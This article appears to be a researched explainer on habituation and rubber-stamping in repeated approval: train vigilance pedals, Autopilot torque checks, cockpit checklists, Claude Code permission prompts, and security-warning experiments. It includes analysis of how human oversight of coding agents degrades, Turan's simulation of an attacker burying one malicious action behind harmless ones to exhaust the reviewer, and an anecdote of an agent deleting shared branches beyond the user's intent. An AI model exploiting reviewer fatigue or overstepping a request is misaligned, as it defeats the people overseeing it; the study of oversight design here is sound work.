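# Habituation and rubber-stamping when people must keep renewing authorization

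## What renewed authorization is meant to prove

Renewed authorization is permission that lapses unless a person confirms it again, either at intervals or before each action. Train drivers renew it hundreds of times in a working day. *Conditions to be fulfilled by automatic vigilance devices used in international traffic* (2001), a leaflet of the International Union of Railways (UIC), sets the rules for locomotives that cross borders. Above 20 km/h, the driver must keep a pedal, handle or knee control pressed and release it briefly at least once every 30 seconds. If the driver holds it down longer than that, or releases it without pressing it again, an audible alarm sounds within 2.5 seconds. Within another 2.5 seconds, the equipment cuts the traction power and applies the emergency brake. A four-hour run at speed therefore requires at least 480 releases, nearly all of them when nothing is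 wrong with the train.

Railway engineers call this equipment a vigilance device, or an alerter in North America. Each release of the pedal is an acknowledgement, the act that answers a prompt. Similarly, drivers of some cars nudge the steering wheel when reminded, airline pilots answer "closed" or "set" to checklist items, and programmers click "approve" before an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by issuing its own commands) can run its next command.

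An acknowledgement can be taken to show any of four things, from weakest to strongest: presence, that somebody is at the controls; wakefulness, that the person is awake; attention, that they are following the situation closely enough to notice a red signal or a stopped lorry; and judgement, that they have considered this particular action and found it acceptable. Someone can be present but asleep, awake but distracted, or watching the road closely without an opinion on whether the car should be changing lanes. This becomes a problem when equipment that can detect only presence produces a record that people later read as evidence of judgement.

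### What the equipment registers

UIC gives the purpose of the vigilance device as ensuring the driver's "fitness and control of his/her vehicle", but the circuit detects only a control changing position. A slumped body or a heavy bag could keep a pedal pressed, so the device sets a 30-second limit on holding it down. With that limit, the device gives good evidence of presence and, after a delay, fair evidence of wakefulness. If a driver collapses onto the pedal just after releasing it, the train runs for up to 35 seconds before the brakes come on, which at 100 km/h is nearly a kilometre.

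In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Railroad Locomotive Safety Standards* (2015) set a higher aim, defining an alerter as a device that promotes "continuous, active locomotive engineer attentiveness" by monitoring what the engineer does with the controls. The section on timing, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph, or one check every two-thirds of a mile at any speed. Moving the throttle or a brake handle, or sounding the horn or bell, restarts the clock, so an engineer who is busy driving may never hear the alarm. This comes closer to measuring attention than a pedal does, but it still falls short. US accident investigators found that inputs that do not show continuing engagement can also reset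 the timer, the trade magazine ISHN reported.

In cars, the gap between what the sensor detects and what the maker wants to know is wider. Several driver-assistance systems steer and brake by themselves but need the driver to supervise, and they check on the driver by sensing small turning forces, or torque, on the steering wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this method after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, in which a Tesla using its Autopilot system drove into a lorry crossing its path. The investigators reasoned that driving is a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, so they called steering torque "a poor surrogate means" of determining engagement. The car detected the Williston driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was under automated control. His case illustrates a system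 that demanded too little of the driver more than a driver who responded to prompts without paying attention.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, provides better evidence about empty answers. It describes drivers who crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to tell, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. These cases show that a driver can satisfy the sensor without watching the road, but because they are all crashes, they don't show how often this happens.

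A captain who answers "closed" to the checklist item "Doors?" asserts that he has looked and that the doors are shut, but from the other seat his colleague can check only that he spoke. Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed airline crews at work and counted 43 replies given without an effective visual check. In one case, the captain answered "closed" while looking down at his flight bag, although the aft cargo door was open and the overhead panel showed it. Only some of the 43 replies were wrong. The rest were true by luck or because somebody had set the item correctly earlier, and a cockpit transcript would not distinguish them from replies by pilots who had looked.

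An AI agent's permission prompt is meant to prove that the user has judged the proposed action, rather than just that the user is awake. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has by default asked users for approval before it runs commands or changes files. The software registers only a keypress, much as a locomotive's safety pedal registers only a foot. Even a user who reads the command may be unable to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies of the code on his own machine. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. To refuse that command for the right reason, the user has to read it, know the difference between local and shared branches, and remember which he meant.

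### Why a missed prompt costs more than an empty answer

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops, or refuses to act, when confirmation does not arrive. The European vigilance device, for example, brakes the train if the driver does nothing or if the device's own electricity supply fails, so a power failure cannot be mistaken for the driver's confirmation. After an emergency stop, UIC requires the driver to take a further positive step besides pressing the pedal, such as releasing the brakes or switching the power back on, before the train can move again.

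Cars and software fail closed in milder ways. Autopilot shuts off for the rest of a trip after too many alerts, according to Popular Science's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US*. When Claude Code asks about each step, it waits for an answer, so a user of the default settings cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, hands most of these decisions to a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to turn to the user. If it is running with no user to ask, the program terminates.

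Stopping when nobody answers is the right response if the person has died, fainted or gone home. But someone who is still there is penalized immediately for every missed prompt, whether by an emergency stop with a train full of passengers or by the loss of a night's computing because a question sat unanswered from ten past six. Answering without looking usually has no bad consequences, because usually nothing is wrong. The safeguard against absence therefore trains people who are present to respond quickly. A driver who wants to keep to the timetable has every reason to do so, and 2.5 seconds between buzzer and brake is enough time to move a foot but hardly enough to reconsider whether the train should be moving.

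Having to keep renewing authorization also gives people a reason to get rid of the prompt. In *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once an agent's sessions run for hours or several run in parallel. This may lead users to turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

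### Five causes of an unexamined answer

At least five different processes can lead people to stop examining what they authorize while they keep giving acknowledgements. The usual explanation, that they stop paying attention, is true but incomplete.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Someone who moves in next to a church hears the bells all night for a week and then stops noticing them. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes a 2009 definition, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", which excludes cases where the senses or muscles have tired. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists other characteristics, including that the response partly recovers after a break and fades faster when the stimulus comes more often. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review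 evidence that an organism that has learned to ignore a stimulus in one setting may notice it again in another. If that holds for alarms, a test in an unfamiliar laboratory could make people look more alert than they are at their own desks.

Habit is a learned response that a cue triggers without deliberation, as when a driver setting out for the supermarket on Saturday ends up on the road to the office. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes habit from habituation, which affects whether a person notices a stimulus and requires no action. On a locomotive, the two would have opposite effects. A driver who had habituated to the buzzer would respond late or miss it, and the train would brake. A driver with a strong pedal habit would respond promptly and reliably, so the driver with the best response log might be the one who thinks about it least. Habit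 can also supply the words of a reply. An NTSB (2012) safety alert describes an MD-82 airliner that crashed after taking off from Madrid with its flaps retracted; the first officer had called out the correct flap setting, although the instruments showed a different one.

Fatigue is a loss of capacity through lack of sleep, long hours or sustained effort. The word causes confusion here because it also appears in "alarm fatigue" and "approval fatigue". Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" for the state in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", whatever the cause, so even a well-rested developer can reach it by mid-morning.

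Learned distrust of false alarms is a belief, and often a correct one. When a car's alarm goes off in every high wind, the neighbours still hear it, but they have concluded that it does not mean a thief. The evidence supports this conclusion, but it will be wrong when a thief does come.

People over-rely on a machine because it has worked well, unlike an alarm they distrust for its poor record. Few people, for example, check a calculator's addition. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* uses the term "automation complacency" for the effect of over-reliance on drivers, which includes both unintentional mind-wandering and intentional misuse. In the Williston case, the investigators concluded that the driver's pattern of use indicated over-reliance on Autopilot and that he was not attentive before the crash, but they could not determine from the evidence why he was inattentive.

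These causes need different remedies, so it matters which one is responsible. Changing a prompt's appearance may restore a response weakened by habituation, but it won't help someone who needs sleep. Rest won't restore trust in an alarm that is usually wrong. Fewer false alarms should reduce distrust, but if they come from a better machine, its supervisor may have more reason to rely on it. The behavior alone seldom identifies the cause. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline, but so would a growing habit of clicking, tiredness, a reasonable inference from 50 harmless prompts that the next one is harmless, or rising confidence in an agent that has made no mistakes so far.

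### What a high approval rate leaves open

Rubber-stamping means approving a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. Whether someone is rubber-stamping depends on what they would have done with a bad request, so a long run of approvals does not by itself prove it. A careful reviewer who receives only good requests will approve all of them. Someone who reads every line but lacks the knowledge to spot a problem, or the authority to act on one, is still rubber-stamping.

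Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and infers from this high rate that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. That concession weakens the inference considerably, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. A reviewer who reads all 100 requests and refuses the three harmful ones approves 97%, and so does one who refuses three at random. Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode gave the figure as 93%, and a rise to 97% could mean that users have grown careless, that the agent now proposes fewer harmful commands, or that a different mix of people is using it.

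Anthropic's comparison with another kind of dialogue helps somewhat. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are clearly able to refuse. But a plan offers more to object to than a single command does, and a user may reject one over taste rather than danger.

One way to tell the two reviewers apart is to give them a request known to be bad. In the same experiment, the research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the broad conclusion, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". But Anthropic published the figure to support replacing human approval with its own automatic reviewer, and the testers worked in an environment set up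 for the study, with no code of their own to lose. Some of those who clicked "approve" may have read the command and judged, poorly, that it could do no harm there. The catch rate measures whether bad requests get through, and finding out whether anyone looked at them requires another method, such as eye tracking. A NASA researcher writing for the Flight Safety Foundation reports that eye-tracking studies of pilots found that they sometimes did not look and sometimes looked but did not see.

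## What theory predicts about repeated approval

A catch rate tells how many bad requests a reviewer stops. Someone who relies on the approvals afterwards needs a different figure: how much likelier a request is to be safe now that a person has approved it. Probability theory expresses this as a likelihood ratio, the chance that the reviewer approves a safe request divided by the chance that the same reviewer approves a dangerous one:

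P(approve | safe) / P(approve | dangerous)

Multiplying the odds that a request is safe before review by this ratio gives the odds after approval. If a reviewer approves everything, the ratio is 1 and approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true if a reviewer refuses every twentieth request without reading any.

### The worth of one approval

In an invented example, an agent makes 100,000 requests, of which 100, or 1 in 1,000, are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses 80% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the safe ones. That leaves 20 dangerous requests among 94,925 approved, about 1 in 4,700. The likelihood ratio, which is the approval rate for safe requests divided by the rate for dangerous ones, is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. A hurried reviewer refuses 5% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones, which leaves 95 dangerous requests among 97,997 approved, about 1 in 1,030. Here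 the ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or 1.03, so an approval is almost no evidence that a request is safe.

The ratio depends mainly on the catch rate. People only tolerate a reviewer who approves nearly all safe requests, so the top of the fraction stays close to 1 and the ratio is roughly 1 divided by the share of dangerous requests that get through. Catching half of the dangerous requests gives a ratio of about 2, and catching nine in ten gives about 10. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, so their ratio could not exceed 1.16 even if they approved every harmless command.

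Small risks also add up over repeated approvals. If the risk at each request is independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action goes ahead in 1,000 requests is 63% with no reviewer, 61% with the hurried reviewer and 18% with the careful reviewer. Over 10,000 requests, the careful reviewer's figure rises to 86%. Even good approvals therefore give much weaker assurance about a whole project than about a single command.

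The careful reviewer approves 94.9% of all requests and the hurried one 98.0%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking such a rate over time, since a user who disagrees with an agent less and less may be growing acquiescent rather than responding to a better agent. The arithmetic gives this idea some support when dangerous requests are rare. If the invented agent stopped making dangerous requests altogether, the careful reviewer's approval rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A rise of three points would have to come from the harmless requests, either because the reviewer had stopped questioning them or because they had begun to look less suspicious.

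### Why most alarms are false

The careful reviewer's refusals are far less accurate than the approvals. The reviewer refuses 80 dangerous requests and 4,995 safe ones, so the agent's user sees about 62 needless refusals for each useful one.

An automatic detector has the same problem. Suppose it flags 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of safe ones. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous, it flags 99 dangerous requests and 999 safe ones, so about ten in every eleven flags are false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one correct flag. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one safe request in 1,000, which is about the same as the share of requests that are dangerous. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when the event is rare, monitors for coding agents may raise more false alarms than correct flags, even at a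 false-positive rate that seems low. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is.

Designers often accept more false alarms because they fear a missed emergency more. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they set alarm thresholds very low, so most alarms are false, and operators who learn this may respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and its size is hard to predict. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different false-alarm rates.

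A reviewer who reasoned perfectly would also refuse less often as danger became rarer. Refusal makes sense when the probability that a request is dangerous, times the harm of approving it, exceeds the probability that it is safe, times the harm of refusing it needlessly. If both mistakes are equally harmful and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, refusal makes sense only when the request's details are more than 999 times as likely to appear in a dangerous request as in a safe one. If a missed danger instead does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the details need hardly point toward danger. Leniency about rare dangers can therefore come from sound reasoning, provided that the reviewer judges both harms correctly.

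People who search images for rare targets do shift in this direction. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A verdict of "nothing there" therefore became weaker evidence that no target was present, with its likelihood ratio falling from at most 14 to at most 3.3. Searchers also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so part of the change is a stricter standard for reporting one. But they also search less, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. A catch rate measured in a test full of dangerous items may therefore overstate how many a reviewer catches at work, where such items are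 rare. The gap could be large in practice, because Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1%.

### When it pays to ignore a warning

So far the calculation has treated a reviewer's time as free. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, put a price on it. Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, rejected the common view that people who ignore security advice are lazy or ignorant. He argued that they are declining a bad bargain. Advice is worth following only if

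cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

and he thought that most advice failed this test. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and costs each victim ten hours of cleaning up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

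Herley applied the test to phishing, in which criminals lure people to a fake copy of a website such as a bank's. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. He also examined certificate errors, the messages a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so the messages appeared almost only on honest sites with an expired or badly configured certificate. Herley knew of no user whom such a message had saved from harm, and concluded that practically all the messages were false alarms. His figures describe the web of 2009, but the inequality does not depend on them.

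It also fits permission prompts. Suppose that careful reading raises a user's catch rate from 5% to 80%, and that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Each careful reading then has a 0.00075 probability of preventing harm. If a bad command takes an hour to repair, a reading saves 2.7 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes to read a long command. If the repair takes ten hours, a reading saves 27 seconds. A developer may therefore be right to skim prompts about a disposable test project, but skimming would be too risky with a company's customer database. People learn from typical prompts, after which nothing bad happens, even though warnings usually describe the worst case.

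The person who approves a prompt may not be the one harmed by a bad approval. Herley argues that American banks refunded most victims of fraud, so even advice that worked would have saved the user little or nothing. That explains the user's choice but does not show that the choice is good for everybody. If an agent's bad command wastes an hour for its user and for each of nine colleagues, the user has reason to spend 2.7 seconds on the prompt, but the group would want the user to spend 27. The train driver who answers a buzzer by reflex also puts his passengers at risk. Even a perfectly rational reviewer will look too briefly when the harm falls mainly on others, and no redesign of the prompt changes that reviewer's incentives.

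Herley's conclusion holds, at least for phishing, even when losses to people other than the user are counted. He valued a minute a day from every American adult online at $15.9 billion a year, compared with $60 million in direct losses, whoever bore them, and $96 million in victims' time. He mentions but does not count the banks' damaged reputations and extra support calls, which would have to be enormous to reverse the result. The objection is stronger where one mistake can hurt many people at once, as on a railway or a shared server.

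Each team that adds a warning also leaves users with less attention for other teams' warnings. Herley compares these teams to villagers who overgraze a common pasture. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags likewise treated attention as a scarce shared resource, and they recommended rationing interruptions as well as improving their design.

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) used real money to test whether users weigh costs and risks in this way. They had 150 paid online workers keep up to $5 in a simulated bank account and told each of them the chance that a hack would empty it (1%, 20% or 50%). They also offered two-factor authentication, a second login step that took time but cut the risk by a stated amount. Slightly more than half of the participants made the choice that paid best. At medium risk, 58% did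 so in the first game and 69% in the second, but participants facing the lowest risk did much worse. People also tended to stick with their first decision, which is closer to habit than to calculation. Herley's argument requires users to judge well when risks are tiny, which is where these participants judged worst. However, they made only one choice per game and never faced a stream of prompts.

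### A reviewer who wears out

Herley's arithmetic gives each minute of attention the same value. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models attention that declines with use. An automatic guard gives each action of a coding agent a risk score. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the guard escalates the rest, meaning that it holds them for a person to approve or refuse. The person's reliability, r, is the probability of catching a dangerous action at the l-th review:

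r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews that they can do perfectly. After that, reliability drops by the slope at every further review until it reaches the floor, r_min. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives:

- at the 25th review, 1 − 0.02 × 0 = 1.00, so the reviewer catches every dangerous action;
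- at the 45th review, 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.60;
- at the 65th review, 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.20, where reliability stays from then on.

Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions and varied the guard's threshold. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or the worn-out reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's misses but adds to the reviewer's. With a capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. As the escalation rate increases, safety therefore rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. The pattern was the same with a capacity of 50, where 22% got through at the best setting, which escalated 72% of actions, and 39% got through when the guard escalated everything.

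An attacker could exploit the decline in the reviewer's reliability. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind harmless ones. If a guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews before the malicious one arrives. By the 45th review, the reviewer's reliability is down to 0.60, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard escalates 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays reliable for about 100 harmless actions, after which the attack begins to work against this guard too.

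These results come from a simulation, and the inverted U follows from its main assumption, the fatigue curve, which Turan chose rather than measured on people. He acknowledges that the result describes a plausible model rather than real reviewers. A gentler decline would raise the best escalation rate, and with no decline, escalating everything would be safest again. The starting point is certainly too generous, because Turan's reviewer would refuse every dangerous command early in a session, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17%. The model also has no breaks, so reliability depends on the number of reviews and never recovers.

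The choice of actions matters just as much. Turan picked difficult cases and labelled them himself, and 83 of the 125 count as dangerous. Even a perfect guard, which escalated only those 83, would send the reviewer more than three times as many actions as they have capacity for, and by the formula about 37% of the dangerous actions would still get through. So most of the 42% in the headline result comes from how many of the actions are dangerous. In ordinary use, dangerous actions are rare, so nearly all the reviews that tire the reviewer would be false alarms. A selective guard might then help more than it does in the simulation, but these 125 actions cannot show how much.

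The assumption is widespread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes repeated approval requests as eroding scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and notes that the volume of activity multiplies with the number of agents. There is also a little evidence that selecting cases for review helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 comparison in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket oversight at a false-positive rate of 1%, but cautions that this was one comparison at one setting.

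### Telling the causes apart

Turan calls the decline fatigue, but any of the five causes could produce the same curve. They should produce different results, though, when something about the work changes.

Changing how a prompt looks distinguishes habituation from fatigue. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could switch on a light at the front of a chamber and did so less and less over half an hour. When the researchers moved the light to the rear, the rats' responding rose above baseline, which muscle fatigue would have prevented. In the mathematical model of *Habituation as optimal filtering*, the response recovers more when the new stimulus differs more from the old one, so a new shade of grey on a warning box should achieve little. Any recovery should be temporary, because people can habituate to the new version too.

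A break is a weaker test for telling fatigue from habituation, because both should lessen after it. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* explains why habituation may fade only in part. In its model, the effect of recent exposures fades with time, but a familiar setting keeps bringing the stimulus to mind. A developer back from a two-week holiday would be rested, but the same desk and screen could restore much of the old indifference to approval requests.

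Fewer false alarms should reduce distrust, but only after people have had time to notice that the prompts have become more accurate. Removing false alarms usually also means fewer prompts, which should slow habituation and reduce fatigue, so any of these effects could explain an improvement in how carefully people examine prompts. A decline would be easier to interpret, because over-reliance would be the likely cause.

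Raising the stakes should affect deliberate choices most. People who skim because reading is not worth the time ought to read more when a mistake would do more harm, but people who approve by reflex can do so before they have considered the harm. Higher stakes may also only partly offset the tendency to miss rare problems. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, but that prevalence had a stronger influence. According to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, habituation depends on the intensity of the stimulus. Higher stakes don't necessarily make a prompt more intense, since a prompt to delete a customer database may look exactly like a prompt to rename a file.

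The table sets out these predictions. Those for habit, distrust and over-reliance follow mainly from how the causes are defined.

| Cause | Rest | Changed appearance | Fewer false alarms | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Partial recovery; some of the loss can last for weeks | Recovery until the new version becomes familiar | Slower loss, if prompts come less often | Little change unless the prompt itself becomes more intense |
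| Habit | Little change | Improvement if the old response no longer works | Fewer repetitions to strengthen the habit, but an existing one persists | Little change unless something interrupts the response |
| Fatigue | Recovery | Little change | Slower loss, because there is less work | Extra effort for a while, without restoring capacity |
| Learned distrust of false alarms | Little change | Little change unless people take it for a new and better alarm | Recovery as people experience the better record | More checking, if people know that the stakes have risen |
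| Over-reliance on a machine | Little change | Little change | No improvement, and possibly less checking | More checking, if people believe that the machine could fail |

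## Laboratory experiments on attention to repeated warnings

If habituation makes people overlook a warning, changing how the warning looks should restore some of their attention. Researchers, mostly at Brigham Young University, tested this prediction on computer security warnings, such as messages about malicious software or websites with faulty certificates. Earlier studies had not established why people ignored such warnings. Vance and colleagues reviewed eleven of these studies and found that seven had inferred habituation without measuring it. In one, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings, but they could have given that explanation because they had stopped believing warnings, not because they had stopped noticing them.

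### What the instruments record

A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracks blood oxygen levels in different parts of the brain, which change with the activity of nearby nerve cells. When someone sees the same picture again, many regions respond less strongly, an effect called repetition suppression. The scanner measures the brain in cubes about 3 mm across, so researchers can tell whether the change occurs in areas that process vision. They still have to infer what the person was thinking, and they disagree about why the response weakens. Vance and colleagues describe two explanations. Nerve cells that have just been active may need time to recover, or a picture that matches the viewer's expectations may need less processing. In the second case, the viewer could still recognize the picture well despite the weaker response.

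An eye tracker counts fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, even if they don't consciously remember it. The tracker shows where people looked and for how long, but not whether they understood what they saw.

Mouse tracking records how the cursor moves while someone deals with a warning. It needs no special equipment, so researchers can use it unobtrusively on people's own computers. It is also the least direct of the three methods, because a person can read a message closely without moving the mouse. Anderson, Vance and colleagues therefore called it "a surrogate for attention" in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016).

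### The drop at the second exposure

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual-processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each later exposure. If most of the drop comes that early, cutting identical prompts from 50 to 25 would prevent little of it.

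The team then designed a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. Responses to it declined more slowly, both in the scanner and in a mouse-tracking experiment. The 2016 paper on the same design reports samples of 25 people for fMRI and 80 for mouse tracking. The researchers tested twelve variations in the scanner and kept the four that held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle, and making it zoom towards the viewer. Picking the best four of twelve favors variations that did well by luck, so the mouse-tracking experiment, which used only those four, is the fairer test of the design.

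### Five days in the scanner

A single session cannot show whether attention returns overnight. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, therefore scanned people at the same time on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they lay in the scanner. The 2018 paper by Vance and colleagues reports the same experiment in more detail. The team recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 and lost one to a scanner fault. Each day, the other 15 saw 260 images for three seconds each:

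- 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each;
- 20 other warnings, once in each of the four variations;
- 20 ordinary software screens, four times each;
- 20 software screens that were new that day and never came back.

The new screens were a check on fatigue, because a tired person should respond less to everything, including screens they have never seen. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to rate the severity of each image by pressing a button, and participants did so 99.8% of the time.

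Attention fell over the week. The average number of fixations per image dropped 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and the time people spent looking fell 11%, from 2.35 to 2.08 of the three seconds available. By the last day, participants had seen each warning up to 20 times but still looked at it for more than two-thirds of the time it was on the screen. However, they were lying in a scanner with nothing else to look at, unlike people on a working day.

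Attention partly recovered overnight. In the team's statistical model, each repetition within a day reduced the number of fixations by about a quarter of a fixation, or about three-quarters between the first viewing and the fourth. By the first viewing of the next day, participants had regained 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half the loss. Brain responses also recovered overnight, though not measurably on the fifth day. The eye-tracking data suggest that recovery shrank over the week, but the fMRI data do not confirm this.

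Vance and colleagues describe the changing warnings as substantially more resistant to habituation, but the eye-tracking results show a more modest advantage. Fixations on changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than fixations on fixed ones within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week. The evidence from looking time is weaker. Vance and colleagues call the advantage significant on this measure too in an appendix, but by the usual two-sided test it misses the 5% threshold both within a day and across days. Neither eye movements nor brain responses recovered better overnight with changing warnings than with fixed ones.

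The fMRI evidence for the changing design should also be treated with some caution. The researchers searched the whole brain for regions that showed the predicted difference, then used the same data to measure the difference in those regions, which tends to exaggerate an effect. They have much stronger evidence that people habituate than they have about how much the changing design helps.

### Three weeks of app permissions

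Participants in the scanner rated warnings but never had to act on one. In their second experiment, Vance and colleagues recorded decisions instead of attention. Students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. It offered ten little-known apps a day. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested.

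The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. The researchers also warned them in the instructions that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Adherence meant refusing an app that asked for any of the four permissions.

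Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included in the analysis. Fifty-five of them saw a message that always looked the same apart from the permissions it listed, and the other 47 saw it in 16 designs, half of them animated. Students saw an average of 4.74 messages per weekday, and 37% of all messages listed a forbidden permission.

Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, students with the fixed message refused 55%, and those with the changing message refused 76%. Students were at first up to 7.7 times as likely to install a safe app as a risky one. By the end, that maximum had fallen to 2.2 for the fixed message and 4.2 for the changing one. The changing message preserved much of each approval's value as evidence that an app was safe, but students still installed nearly a quarter of the risky apps.

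A break from the messages seemed to help here too. The odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without any messages, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero.

Forgetfulness does not seem to explain the decline. In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Distrust of the warnings is harder to rule out, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it was true of both groups and that adherence still stayed high in the group that saw the changing message.

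Their reply accounts for only part of the decline. Adherence fell by 32 points with the fixed message and by 11 with the changing one, so the new designs prevented about two-thirds of the loss. Distrust or a reasonable wish to save time could explain the remaining 11 points. A student who refused an app had to find another, and every app after the first three had an even chance of being risky too. Students who noticed that risky apps did no harm had the kind of reason to stop refusing that Herley described. The 21-point difference between the messages may not all reflect habituation either, since a message that flips or swings into view could also interrupt a habit of clicking.

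The students also had an easier task than many reviewers. They had to spot four known items in a short list, and these items appeared in more than a third of the messages. People miss more targets when the targets are rare, so adherence could be lower where only one request in a thousand is dangerous.

### Security warnings beside ordinary software

People learn to associate security warnings with trouble, so they might habituate to warnings more slowly than to other things on a screen. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, tested this by scanning 22 people. Each person saw 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each in random order, along with 20 software screens that appeared only once. They said whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience.

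Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary software screens in three brain regions, including the right anterior insula, which other research links to the anticipation of harm. But repetition weakened the responses to both by about the same amount, and the decline continued through all six viewings. The only clear difference in the rate of decline was in the dorsal visual streams, which process visual information. The response to software screens fell faster there, but it was also stronger initially and so had more room to decline. Learned fear of warnings seems to offer little protection against habituation. It might offer more outside the laboratory, because the researchers had told participants that the warnings were mock images with no connection to their own property.

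As the images repeated, activity rose in regions of the default mode network, which becomes more active when people are less engaged in a task. Kirwan and colleagues suggest that participants' minds were wandering more, though they inferred this from the location of the activity and did not ask participants what they were thinking about. General tiredness is a less likely explanation, because in almost every region the screens that appeared only once drew a stronger response than the last showing of repeated images.

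### Habituation that spreads from notifications

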